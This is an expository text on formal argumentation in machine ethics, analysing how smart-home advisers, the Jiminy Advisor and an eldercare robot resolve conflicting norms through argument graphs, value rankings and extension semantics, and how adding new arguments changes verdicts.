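Liao and colleagues use the preferred semantics because they want to accept as many arguments together as possible. When this produces several extensions, they choose the one whose values rank highest. In the example, they rank the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health.

This ranking compares single values, but each extension promotes several. {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. To compare the extensions, Liao and colleagues extend, or "lift", the ranking from single values to sets, using two rules from work by Modgil and Prakken.

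- Under the *elitist* rule, a set V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains some value that no member of V₁ ranks below.
- Under the *democratic* rule, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ contains one that ranks at least as high.

When all the values can be ranked in a single order, as they can here, the elitist rule compares the lowest value in each set and the democratic rule compares the highest. The highest value in {B, E} is legality and the highest in {A, C, E} is responsibility, so the democratic rule selects the police call. The lowest value in both sets is health, so the elitist rule leaves a tie. Even if everyone agrees on the facts, the arguments, the attacks and the ranking of values, whether the house has a verdict depends on which rule is used.

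Neither rule obviously captures what matters. The democratic rule compares only the top value in each set, so with this ranking any extension that promotes legality beats any that doesn't, however many other values the second one promotes. That comes close to the automatic victory for the law that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid. The elitist rule is stranger, because promoting an additional value can hurt an extension but never help it. The tie exists because both sides claim to promote health. If B were not labelled "health", the police call would win, and if A were not, the police call would lose.

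When the adviser consults the values also matters. Bench-Capon's value-based method uses the ranking to cancel attacks before computing extensions, whereas Liao and colleagues compute the extensions first and then rank them. Suppose we compare the arguments in pairs by the elitist rule and cancel any attack on a higher-ranked target. C's lowest value, good to consumers, ranks above B's lowest, health, so B's attack on C fails. C then defeats B, and A survives as well.

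| Lifting rule | Applied to whole extensions | Applied to single arguments first |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | {B, E}: call the police | {B, E}: call the police |
| Elitist | tie | {A, C, E}: do not call |

Each of these procedures gives the same answer every time if somebody has fixed the ranking and the rule beforehand, but the choice of procedure is arbitrary. A tie-breaker that is public and settled in advance has some merit even if its exact form is arbitrary, because people can predict it and object to it, but it is a poor justification to offer a family whose child now has a police record.

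The adviser's explanations can hide the reason for choosing one position over the other, which is the ranking together with the lifting rule. For the police call, Liao and colleagues would have the adviser report that B is acceptable because all its attackers are defeated, A and C by B itself and D by E. The opposite decision can be explained in the same way, by saying that A and C are acceptable because they defeat B. Both explanations are correct, but they show only that each position can defend itself. Liao and colleagues recognise this, and say that a better explanation would also present the rejected extensions and contrast them with the chosen one.

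They expect certification authorities to supply the ranking when they approve a product, although users might set it themselves where little is at stake. They leave two problems open. People may need another round of argument to rank the values. The order in which the parties submit their norms may also be unfair, because a user who has seen the manufacturer's and the law's norms can write her own in response. In the smart home, a family that knew about the democratic rule could claim that its own argument also promotes legality, perhaps on the grounds that parental discipline prevents later offences. Both extensions would then contain the top value, so the police call would lose its advantage.

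### Jiminy without a ranking of values

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) drop the overall ranking. They assume no fixed order among values or stakeholders, because the stakeholders may not agree on one, and they compare the stakeholders to sovereign states, which international law does not rank. The adviser tries to resolve a dilemma in stages and gives some stakeholders priority over others only as a last resort. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a later work, describes the same strategy and presents the architecture's main benefit as keeping the stakeholders' norms separate, which makes the norms easier to change.

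The new example is a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway. It records its users and picks up evidence of a grave danger to society.

| Argument | Source of the norms | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | law | The device should comply with the law. | Privacy |
| Privacy | user | The device should protect its users' privacy. | Law, Report, Collect |
| Report | user | The device should report the danger to the authorities. | none |
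| Collect | manufacturer | In view of the danger, the device should collect data without the users' permission. | Law, Privacy, GDPR |
| GDPR | law and manufacturer | The company should comply with the EU's data protection regulation. | Collect |

At the first stage, the adviser judges each party's arguments separately. The law's norms support Law and the manufacturer's support Collect. The user's norms support Privacy, which defeats the user's own argument for reporting the danger. Each of these recommendations conflicts with the other two.

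At the second stage, the adviser puts the parties' arguments into one graph and adds the attacks between them. The graph has two preferred extensions. Apart from undisputed statements of fact, they are {Collect, Report} and {Privacy}. Law is in neither extension because Collect attacks it and no argument compatible with Law attacks Collect.

At the third stage, the adviser pools the norms themselves, so an argument can combine norms from different parties. The GDPR argument appears only now because it needs both a legal norm that applies the regulation to companies that do business in Norway and a norm from the manufacturer that registration there counts as doing business. GDPR defends Law by attacking Collect. Pooling the norms has made the disagreement worse, since there are now three preferred extensions: {Law, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} and {Privacy, GDPR}.

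The combined argument can also help settle the choice between extensions. In a variant of the example, a permission not to protect users' privacy replaces the legal norm about data protection. The combined argument then defeats both Privacy and Collect, because a permission counts as an exception and overrides ordinary obligations. This leaves one extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger, without anyone having to rank the parties.

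The original example needs the fourth stage, where the adviser applies its own norms about whose norms take priority. If the device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. The law also takes priority over the user if there is a grave danger; otherwise the user takes priority. With the danger present, these priorities cancel or reverse the attacks on Law and GDPR. Law then defeats Privacy, which was the only argument against Report, so {Law, Report, GDPR} is the only result. It is also the grounded extension of the revised graph, whereas the grounded extension in the second and third stages contained no obligations.

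Rankings have therefore come back in a more limited form. These are easier to defend than a universal order of values, since it is reasonable to let a grave danger change how much weight privacy has. The condition about danger also depends on evidence, which the parties can dispute, and the adviser does not let a party activate a priority in its own favour using only its own contested claims. But the verdict still depends on who wrote the priorities. If the norm about danger favoured the user over the law, the result would be {Privacy, GDPR}, and the speaker would not report the danger.

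When the adviser stops can also matter. Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive uses it should stop at the first stage that leaves no dilemma, to avoid favouring any party unnecessarily. In general, though, they expect later stages to give better recommendations. For a self-driving car, they propose starting at the first stage and continuing until time runs out. These policies can lead to different recommendations, because a later stage may restore a conflict that an earlier one removed. The second stage removed the conflict between Law and Privacy by rejecting Law, and the third stage brought it back.

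### One cautious answer or several bold ones

When a graph contains balanced conflicts, as can happen in both versions of Jiminy, the single grounded extension may contain nothing about what to do. The preferred extensions contain more but may support incompatible actions. Liao and colleagues chose the preferred semantics for their 2023 example, noting that the grounded semantics easily leads to empty recommendations.

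Having several extensions is harmless if they don't conflict about what to do. The 2023 adviser passes on the obligations from every extension when none of those obligations conflict. Sometimes it is also sensible to report that the arguments leave a question open. A committee can then look for more evidence or ask the parties to reconsider. A smart home can't put off the choice in this way, because taking no action means not calling the police. If a cautious verdict gives no recommendation, the outcome depends on the default the designers chose.

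The bolder approach needs a tie-breaker. If a program acted on the first preferred extension it found, its decision could again depend on the order of the arguments. The priorities at Jiminy's fourth stage are a better tie-breaker, but they may still leave more than one extension, or none. Liao and colleagues suggest that the adviser could then let the machine choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that don't conflict. They say they "cannot provide a definitive answer here" on how to choose among the extensions.

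*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) ranks every set of arguments by how close it comes to being acceptable, instead of only dividing sets into acceptable and unacceptable. In one example, a murder suspect named Alex has an alibi, which attacks the argument that Alex is guilty. A witness claims to have seen Alex at the scene, which attacks the alibi, but the witness is unreliable, so the testimony also attacks itself. The only admissible set is the empty one. The set containing just the alibi still comes closer to being acceptable than the set containing guilt and the testimony, which has an internal conflict because the testimony attacks itself.

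One way to rank sets of arguments is to compare them by four kinds of fault: conflicts between members, members that the set fails to defend, arguments that it consistently defends but omits, and outside arguments that it doesn't attack. For each kind, a set does better than another if the other has all of its faults and at least one more. Combining these comparisons gives ranked versions of the familiar semantics. The preferred version favours sets with fewer conflicts, then those with fewer undefended members, and then larger sets.

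Such a ranking helps when outside requirements rule out every extension. Suppose the smart home had to accept the child's claim D, which no extension contains. No argument in {A, C, D} attacks another, but in {B, D} one attacks the other, so the ranking would favour leaving the police out. Skiba and colleagues give a milder case in which Alice and Bob must choose between a holiday in Argentina, which faces two objections, and one in Berlin, which faces one. They favour Berlin because choosing it overrides fewer objections. Counting objections seems reasonable for a holiday, but in a moral dispute people can often change the count by splitting one objection into two or merging two into one.

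The ranking doesn't break the original tie. Skiba and colleagues require the top rank in a ranked version of a semantics to contain all of that semantics' extensions and no other sets, so {B, E} and {A, C, E} share first place. Counting faults instead of comparing lists of them doesn't break the tie either, because both sets are stable and a stable extension has none of the four faults.

Skiba and colleagues also adapt a test that compares two sets by counting the members of each that the other does not attack. In the smart home, each side leaves only E unattacked, so the tie remains. In other graphs the test can rank one extension above another, but it is not transitive. If argument X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, then {X} beats {Y}, {Y} beats {Z}, and {Z} beats {X}. Whichever two sets are compared first, the third beats the winner. These sets are not extensions, but they show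 how the outcome of a pairwise tie-breaker can depend on the order of comparison.

A related method does break the tie. Bengel, Buraglio and colleagues (2025), in *An Extension-Based Argument-Ranking Semantics*, use a ranking of sets of arguments to rank single arguments. Under their main rule, an argument ranks higher if more of the top sets contain it. If two arguments are in equally many top sets, the rule compares them by the sets in the next rank, and so on. Arguments in every extension always rank above those in only some, which rank above those in none.

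In the smart home example, using the preferred ranking, this method puts E first because both extensions contain it. A, B and C are tied at this stage, with one extension each. The next rank consists of {A, C}, {A, E} and {C, E}, the admissible sets one argument short of {A, C, E}. A and C each appear in two of these sets and B appears in none, so A and C, the arguments against calling the police, rank above B.

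This is partly because C helps A. But A would outrank B even if the manufacturer said nothing and C were removed. A can defend itself alone, while B needs E to defend it against the child's medical excuse. The excuse therefore counts against calling the police even though E refutes it and no extension contains it. This could be justified if the sensors might be wrong, since B would fail if E did, but A would not. That is a reason for caution about the evidence, but it has no bearing on the parties' disagreement over whether legality matters more than a family's autonomy.

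## A care robot whose arguments are built from duties

In Hal's case and in the smart home, people decided how to divide the moral considerations into arguments, and a different division could have changed the verdict. A program can instead build the arguments and attacks from a shared set of rules. Beishui Liao, who also worked on Jiminy, tried this on a care robot designed by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson.

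The robot looks after an elderly patient. It can charge its battery, remind her to take her medication, engage her if she has not moved for some time, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. The Andersons call such a machine a *value-driven agent*. It scores each action on seven duties, from 2 (satisfies the duty a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot), and compares the scores using a principle learned from ethicists.

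Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect ethicists to agree about much of what such machines will do, and argue that explicit principles based on this agreement should guide the machines. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, describe a program that works out these principles in dialogue with ethicists. The ethicists say which of two actions is better in a given case, and the program searches for a principle that fits every judgment.

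A principle is a list of clauses. Each clause *u* sets a lower bound u(d) for every duty d. One action is preferable to another under that clause if its score minus the other's is at least u(d) for every d. The bounds can be negative, so an action can be preferable even if it scores lower on one duty, provided it scores higher on another. If the first action is preferable under one clause and the second is preferable under another, the principle gives no reason to choose between them.

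The robot sorts its actions by this principle and performs the top one, but it cannot explain its choice. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) turns the scores and clauses into an argument graph that can supply the explanation.

### From scores to arguments

In the main example, it is time for the patient's medication. The robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree based on an ethicist's examples supplies the scores. The table leaves out the duties concerning lack of interaction and immobility, on which every action scores zero.

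| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these scores are puzzling. For example, it isn't obvious why looking for a task does the patient good, but the graph uses the scores as given.

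The principle has ten clauses, of which four matter here.

| Clause | What the preferable action must do |
|---|---|
| u4 | Do at least 1 point more good, be at most 3 behind on readiness, and be behind on nothing else. |
| u5 | Be at most 1 behind on readiness, and behind on nothing else. |
| u7 | Prevent at least 1 point more harm, be at most 2 behind on doing good and 1 behind on commitments, and not be behind on preventing immobility. |
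| u9 | Be at least 3 ahead on readiness, at most 2 behind on doing good, and behind on nothing else. |

Warning the patient scores 2 points higher than charging the battery on preventing harm, and 1 point lower on both readiness and autonomy. It meets every bound in u7, so it is preferable. It would still be preferable with a greater loss of autonomy, because u7 sets no limit on that loss. The choice between warning the patient and notifying the overseer does depend on autonomy. Both prevent the same harm, but the warning intrudes less, so it is preferable under u5.

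Liao and colleagues build the graph using *assumption-based argumentation*, which starts from a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument derives a conclusion from assumptions by applying rules. It attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions.

Here, each assumption is that a particular action's consequences are acceptable. Only actions that satisfy at least one duty have an assumption, so reminding and engaging are excluded. There are two kinds of rule. Under an action rule, the robot should perform an action if that action's consequences are acceptable. Under a principle rule, if a clause favours one action over another and the favoured action's consequences are acceptable, the other action's consequences are not. Four action rules and six principle rules give ten arguments.

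| Argument | Assumed acceptable | Clause | Conclusion | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | charge | none | Charge. | X5, X6, X7 |
| X2 | warn | none | Warn. | none |
| X3 | notify | none | Notify. | X8 |
| X4 | seek task | none | Seek a task. | X9, X10 |
| X5 | warn | u7 | Charging is not acceptable. | none |
| X6 | notify | u7 | Charging is not acceptable. | X8 |
| X7 | seek task | u4 | Charging is not acceptable. | X9, X10 |
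| X8 | warn | u5 | Notifying is not acceptable. | none |
| X9 | warn | u7 | Seeking a task is not acceptable. | none |
| X10 | notify | u7 | Seeking a task is not acceptable. | X8 |

The graph has no cycles, so it has a single extension, {X2, X5, X8, X9}, and the robot should warn the patient. It should not charge its battery because X5 defeats X1. X5 rests on u7 and the scores for the warning: in this situation, preventing some harm with some loss of autonomy is preferable to staying ready for work. Both actions score −1 for doing good, so that duty plays no part in the explanation.

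An advantage of deriving attacks is that anyone can check them. In a second example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. The step from "fully charged" to "not low" assumes that the battery is working normally, but another sensor reports a fault, so the robot accepts that the battery is low. The readiness score for charging then rises to 2. Liao and colleagues report that the rules stay the same. But by their figures, charging is now 3 ahead of seeking a task on readiness and 2 behind on doing good, which just meets u9. Since u4 still favours seeking a task, the arguments for the two actions should attack each other. The robot should still warn the patient, because the warning defeats both alternatives.

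### Attacks on premises, conclusions and steps

*Structured argumentation* covers methods that build arguments from premises and rules, such as assumption-based argumentation and ASPIC+. *Abstract rule-based argumentation* (Prakken, 2017) traces ASPIC+ back to the work of the philosopher John Pollock. ASPIC+ distinguishes strict rules, which hold without exception, from defeasible rules, which usually hold. It also distinguishes axioms, which nobody can attack, from ordinary premises.

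*Abstraction in Argumentation* (Prakken and de Winter, 2018) summarises the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+. Suppose someone argues that the patient has missed her dose, so the robot should warn her.

- An *undermining* attack denies a premise: she took the tablet before the robot arrived.
- A *rebutting* attack denies a conclusion: a warning would distress her, so the robot should not give one.
- An *undercutting* attack denies that the premise supports the conclusion: her doctor has stopped the prescription, so a missed dose is no reason to warn her.

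The smart home example had all three kinds of attack. The parents' argument rebutted the argument for calling the police, the child's medical excuse undercut it, and the sensor reading undermined the excuse.

ASPIC+ can also rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack then fails if the attacker is weaker than its target, as can happen in value-based argumentation, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. A rebutting attack must target the conclusion of a defeasible rule, because denying what follows strictly from someone's premises doesn't answer their argument unless one also denies a premise or an earlier step.

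In assumption-based argumentation every attack targets an assumption, but adding a suitable assumption to a rule can have the same effect as allowing a rebuttal. In Liao and colleagues' version of the Nixon diamond, the rule that Quakers are pacifists has an extra assumption whose contrary is that Nixon is not a pacifist, so any argument that he is not a pacifist attacks that assumption. Prakken treats assumption-based argumentation as a special case of ASPIC+.

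### When accepted arguments contradict one another

Deriving the attacks from rules does not guarantee sensible conclusions. *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) gives the example of John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring, which suggests that he is married, and often stays out late with his friends, which suggests that he is a bachelor. By strict rules, he has a wife if he is married and does not if he is a bachelor. In an early version of ASPIC, the argument that he has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, but nothing attacks the argument that he is married or the argument that he is a bachelor, so the grounded extension contains both of these unattacked arguments.

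Caminada and Amgoud propose three requirements, which apply to the conclusions of each extension and to those that all extensions share.

- *Direct consistency*: the conclusions do not include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure*: the conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears even after we apply all the strict rules.

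The conclusions about John are directly consistent, because "married" and "bachelor" are not literally each other's negations. They fail closure because they do not include "has a wife". They fail indirect consistency because the strict rules lead to both "has a wife" and "has no wife".

Caminada and Amgoud repair the system by adding reversed versions of the strict rules, called transpositions: if John has a wife, he is not a bachelor, and if he has no wife, he is not married. The two original arguments now have attackers, and neither is in the grounded extension. But a preferred extension can still contain both, because each can attack the argument built against it. Caminada and Amgoud therefore allow rebuttals only against conclusions of defeasible rules. John is then married in one preferred extension and a bachelor in the other. In *Closure and Consistency In Logic-Associated Argumentation*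 (2014), Dung and Thang also list transposition among the conditions under which systems like ASPIC satisfy closure and consistency.

These requirements matter for ethics because obligations can conflict as a group even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a carer has promised an hour to each of three patients but has only two hours left. If we draw an arrow only where two promises conflict, we draw none, and all three are accepted. If we draw mutual attacks between every pair, each extension contains only one promise, although she has time for two. With transposition, any two promises yield an argument that she cannot keep the third. This gives the three preferred extensions we want, each with two promises.

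The care robot could have the same problem. Only clause u7 makes warning the patient preferable to seeking a task. If the ethicists withdrew it, nothing would attack X2 or X4, and the robot would accept the arguments for both actions. Liao and colleagues' rules produce an attack only where the principle favours one action over another, so they don't represent the fact that the robot can do only one thing at a time.

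### What a bare graph leaves out

Prakken and de Winter warn against turning examples into graphs without a theory of what the arguments are. In an example they take from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, Tom proposes a hike. Ben says clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry and they can go.

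Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex drew this as a chain in which Dan's argument attacks Tom's reply, Tom's reply attacks Ben's argument, and Ben's argument attacks the hike. Under Dung's rules, we accept both Dan's and Ben's arguments, even though Dan wants to go and Ben wants to cancel. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex concluded that such graphs need a separate arrow for support. After they added support for the hike and an attack from Dan's argument on Ben's, the hike was accepted.

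Prakken and de Winter instead derived a graph in ASPIC+, with rules under which rain, sunshine and dry clouds exclude one another. The graph has several preferred extensions, some for the hike and some against, so it leaves open whether to go. This seems the best of the three results, since the weather is uncertain. Cohen, Parsons and colleagues (2018) also found that support in structured argumentation does not fit well with support in abstract graphs.

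A method that uses only the graph can also make assumptions that are false of many real arguments. Some methods rate an argument more highly the more defenders it has. Suppose M has one defender, which follows strictly from axioms, while N has two defenders that rest on doubtful premises. These methods rate N higher, although nobody can successfully attack M's defender, because they treat all arguments as equally open to attack. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* (Prakken, 2024) avoids this assumption by measuring an argument's strength by how many ways opponents could successfully attack it as the graph grows.

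Prakken and de Winter still consider abstract graphs useful if they come with a principled account of the arguments and attacks. They point out that in practice the original arguments are always available, so anyone who looks only at the graph is choosing to ignore information. The care robot's graph largely meets their condition. Someone still has to choose the scores and clauses. But unlike arrows drawn for a single case, the clauses apply in every situation the robot meets, so anyone who adjusts one to get a particular verdict may change the verdict elsewhere.

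### Weighing a refusal against a risk

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) consider a similar patient, who refuses medication that she badly needs. The two assumptions are that the robot should respect her autonomy and that it should act for her benefit. Respecting her autonomy means withholding the medication, because she has refused it, while acting for her benefit means giving it, because her health is at risk. Each assumption therefore contradicts the other, which gives two stable extensions, one for each principle. If she had not refused, the robot could satisfy both principles by giving the medication.

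Baldi and colleagues put weights on the facts because they do not want to rank the principles in advance. The risk weighs 7 and the refusal 9. In their program, an attack weighs as much as the lightest fact it relies on. Both attacks rely on both facts, so each weighs 7. The user sets an *inconsistency budget*, and the program may ignore attacks as long as the heaviest one weighs no more than the budget. The weights are not added together, so a budget of 7 is enough to ignore both attacks. With that budget, there is also a stable extension that keeps both principles. It supports giving the medication with weight 7 and withholding it with weight 9. Baldi and colleagues read this as a slight recommendation to withhold it, which a human operator can override.

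The attacks have equal weights, so they do not favour either side. The recommendation comes from comparing 9 for the refusal with 7 for the risk, but the two principles conflict over whether a firm refusal outweighs a serious risk. If the risk weighed 10, the recommendation would be to give the medication. The choice of scales therefore ranks the principles after all, at least for this patient. Prakken, in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, argues that any account of argument strength should make clear which aspect of strength it models. Here one number measures danger and the other reluctance, but the program treats them as amounts of the same thing.

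The extension that keeps both principles also supports two incompatible actions. Baldi and colleagues accept this kind of inconsistency because they want the program to show the conflict to a person, who then decides. That use is sensible, but a robot acting alone would need something more, such as the Andersons' principle, which puts preventing harm ahead of autonomy in their medication example. However, the robot in that example only warns the patient, which is milder than giving a patient medication she has refused.

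### A principle learned from a sequence of cases

Once the scores and clauses are fixed, the order of the arguments doesn't affect the care robot's extensions. Order can still matter when the robot sorts its actions, because it compares them in pairs and the published principle can rank them in a circle. Suppose three actions prevent the same amount of harm (1 point each) and differ only in readiness and doing good.

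| Action | Readiness | Doing good | Preferable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | −1 | L, by u9 |
| L | −2 | 1 | M, by u4 |
| M | 0 | 0 | K, by u4 |

None of the ten clauses reverses any of these preferences. If the robot sorts the actions by comparing them in pairs, the one it compares last wins, as in the pairwise test for ranking extensions. The argument graph contains an odd cycle, and none of the three actions is accepted. This leaves the robot without an instruction, but it exposes a fault in the principle, and sorting would hide that fault. None of the actions in Liao and colleagues' example has these scores, and the robot may never face such a choice.

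The order in which the program receives the ethicists' judgments could also affect which principle it produces, because several principles may fit the same judgments. As Liao and colleagues describe it, GenEth starts with every bound at its lowest value and raises selected bounds until the principle fits all the judgments.

A much simpler learner shows how the order of the judgments could then matter. It keeps its existing clauses and adds one only when they don't cover a new judgment. The new clause requires a lead of at least 1 point on a single duty. The learner uses the first duty on which the preferred action is ahead, in the order preventing harm, autonomy, readiness. In case 1, ethicists prefer an action that is 1 point better on preventing harm and on autonomy. In case 2, they prefer one that is 1 point better on autonomy and on readiness.

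If the learner gets case 1 first, it adds a clause about harm and then has to add one about autonomy to cover case 2. If it gets case 2 first, it adds only the autonomy clause, which also covers case 1. Both principles fit both judgments. But suppose pressing the patient to take her medication is 1 point better on preventing harm and 1 point worse on autonomy than leaving her alone. The two-clause principle gives no preference, while the one-clause principle favors leaving her alone.

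A program could avoid this by learning from all the judgments each time, using a method that ignores their order. The principle would then depend only on the judgments, just as the extensions depend only on the graph. Order would still matter if the ethicists' judgments, or the terms they use to describe cases, depended on what came earlier. GenEth settles the list of duties and the range of scores as cases come in, by resolving contradictions between them, so early cases may influence how ethicists describe later ones.

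Nobody can use the graph to challenge a clause, either. In their example, Liao and colleagues treat only the acceptability of an action's consequences as an assumption, and they leave the link between the principle and its cases to future work. A relative who thinks u7 gives the patient's autonomy too little weight therefore has nothing in the graph to attack. If the cases behind u7 were also arguments in the graph, she could dispute one of them, and everyone could see which of the robot's decisions depended on it.

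## What one new argument can change

If a relative objected to one of the care robot's clauses, she would be adding an argument to a graph that the robot had already judged. In much moral discussion, people likewise reach a view and then reconsider it when someone raises a further point. Order-independence applies only to the complete graph, and people usually have to act before it is complete, so it matters how much one new argument can change the verdict.

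Cayrol and colleagues worked out what can change when one argument is added to a graph. The new argument attacks at least one old argument or is attacked by one, and it does not attack itself. The old arguments all remain, and the attacks among them do not change. A graph enlarged by new arguments or attacks is an *expansion* of the old one, and the expansion is *normal* if every new attack involves at least one new argument. *Disagree and Commit* (2025), a paper on degrees of agreement in dialogues, also assumes that graphs grow by normal expansion.

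The promise example shows most of the changes a new argument can cause. With P alone, the woman goes to meet her friend. Adding Q creates a tie with P. Adding R, which attacks Q, resolves the tie in P's favor, and adding S, which attacks R, restores it. The table continues with T and U, the two arguments about the family dinner, and labels each change using Cayrol and colleagues' classification.

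| Newcomer | Grounded extension afterwards | Change | Preferred extensions afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: stay with the stranger | {} | destructive | {P}, {Q} | questioning |
| R: a crew is there | {P, R} | decisive | {P, R} | decisive |
| S: the crew has left | {S} | altering | {P, S}, {Q, S} | questioning |
| T: go home for dinner | {S} | conservative | {P, S}, {Q, S} | conservative |
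| U: tell the family to start | {S} | conservative | {P, S, U}, {Q, S, U} | expansive |

There are seven types of change.

- A *decisive* change leaves exactly one extension, which is not empty, where there had been several, none, or only the empty one.
- A *restrictive* change reduces the number of extensions but leaves at least two.
- A *questioning* change increases the number of extensions and leaves at least two.
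- A *destructive* change leaves no extension, or only the empty one, where there had been something to accept.
- An *expansive* change keeps the number of extensions the same, and every new extension contains an old one and something more.
- A *conservative* change leaves the extensions exactly as they were.
- An *altering* change keeps the number the same, but at least one old extension does not survive inside any new one.

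The table has no example of a restrictive change because such a change requires at least three initial extensions. If the woman had only P, Q and a third plan, to fetch a doctor, and each plan excluded the other two, there would be three preferred extensions. News that the surgery is closed would reduce them to two.

The types exclude one another, but they do not quite cover every case. Suppose P and Q are tied and someone adds W, "let the friend know that she isn't coming". P attacks W, and W attacks nothing. The preferred extensions change from {P} and {Q} to {P} and {Q, W}. Each old extension is contained in a new one, so the change is not altering. {Q} has grown, so the change is not conservative, and {P} has not, so it is not expansive either.

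Cayrol and colleagues consider decisive changes useful because they reduce ignorance. They consider questioning and destructive changes less welcome because these increase it, though they add that this depends on the application. This ranking is doubtful for moral questions. S raises the number of preferred extensions from one to two, but the woman's earlier certainty rested on the mistaken belief that a crew was there, and S stops her from leaving on that basis.

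### Which changes are possible

The type of change depends mostly on what the newcomer attacks and what attacks it. The table below gives Cayrol and colleagues' main conditions.

| Change | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | exactly when the old extension is empty and nothing attacks the newcomer | certain if the only old extension is empty, nothing attacks the newcomer, and the old graph has no even cycle |
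| Restrictive | never | only if the newcomer attacks an old extension and the old graph has an even cycle |
| Questioning | never | only if the newcomer attacks an old argument and the new graph has an even cycle |
| Destructive | exactly when the old extension is not empty, the newcomer attacks every argument that had no attacker, and something attacks the newcomer | certain if there was a non-empty extension, the newcomer attacks every argument that had no attacker, something attacks it, and the new graph has no even cycle |
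| Expansive | certain if the old extension is not empty and defends the newcomer, which does not attack it | certain if the newcomer attacks no old argument and every old extension defends it |
| Conservative | certain if the old extension is empty and something attacks the newcomer, or if it is not empty, does not defend the newcomer and is not its target | certain if the newcomer attacks no old argument and no old extension defends it |
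| Altering | only if the newcomer attacks the old extension | only if the newcomer attacks an old extension |

The grounded semantics never gives a restrictive or questioning change because it always gives exactly one extension. A new dilemma instead removes arguments from that extension. For example, P had been the only argument without an attacker, but once Q is added, the two attack each other and the grounded extension becomes empty. Under the preferred semantics, adding Q produces a choice between two plans.

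The conditions marked "certain" are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, R causes a decisive change under the preferred semantics even though the old graph had two extensions and an even cycle.

Cayrol and colleagues call a change *monotone* if every old extension lies inside some new one, so that arguments people could accept together before, they can still accept together. Adding an argument is always monotone if it attacks no member of any old extension. An admissible set already attacks every old argument that attacks it, so if the new argument doesn't attack it, the set stays admissible and lies inside some preferred extension of the new graph. Adding R was not monotone, because {Q} had been an extension and afterwards no extension contained Q.

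Under monotony, every old position survives when a new argument is added, but an argument that all the positions shared may no longer be in all of them. Once U is added, both preferred extensions contain it. If someone then proposes V, that a neighbour stay with the stranger while her brother meets the friend, V and P attack each other, as do V and Q. The preferred extensions become {P, S, U}, {Q, S, U} and {V, S, T}. Both old positions survive, but U is no longer in every extension, because she would be home for dinner under the new plan.

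So an argument can lose sceptical acceptance even though nothing new attacks it and every old extension survives. Cayrol and colleagues show that this can't happen if the new argument attacks no argument that belongs to every old extension and the old graph has no *controversial* arguments. An argument is controversial if it attacks and defends the same argument, directly or through a chain. P is controversial here because it attacks T and also defends T by attacking Q, which attacks T too.

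The other property, *priority to recency*, holds if there is at least one new extension and every new extension contains the new argument. Cayrol and colleagues adapted it from the theory of belief revision, where a standard postulate requires a reasoner to accept new information. Under both semantics, it always holds if nothing attacks the new argument, as with R and S. It also holds for U under the preferred semantics, because both extensions defend U against T.

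The method does not favour an argument for coming later. S is in every extension because nothing attacks it, and it would be there even if it had come first. T came after S, and no extension contains it. People can still end up favouring the latest speaker if they recompute the verdict as soon as an argument is made and act on the result, because often nobody has had time to reply.

### When old verdicts are safe

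You can check whether a new argument threatens an existing one by following the arrows. The new argument indirectly attacks the existing one if some path of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from the new one to the existing one. Cayrol and colleagues prove that under the grounded semantics an accepted argument stays accepted unless the new argument attacks it directly or indirectly. The promise does not appear in S, but the path from S to R to Q to P has three steps, and adding S removes P from the grounded extension.

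Under the grounded and preferred semantics, adding any number of new arguments leaves the status of every old argument unchanged, provided no new argument attacks an old one. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*, call a normal expansion that meets this condition *weak*. Both semantics satisfy directionality, the principle that an argument's status depends only on its attackers, their attackers, and so on. In a weak expansion, this chain never leads from an old argument to a new one. Every old extension is therefore contained in a new one, and the old arguments in any new extension form an old extension. An old argument that was in every extension is still in every extension, one that was in only some is still in only some, and one that was in none is still in none. The number of extensions can't fall, but it can grow, because the new arguments may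 bring a dilemma of their own.

Under the stable semantics, an unrelated argument can change the result, because an extension must attack every argument outside it, including those that have nothing to do with the question. If P and Q attack each other and there are no other arguments, {P} and {Q} are both stable extensions. Suppose a third argument is added whose only content is that it should itself be rejected, so that it attacks itself and nothing else. No extension can contain it, because it conflicts with itself, and neither P nor Q attacks it, so the graph no longer has a stable extension.

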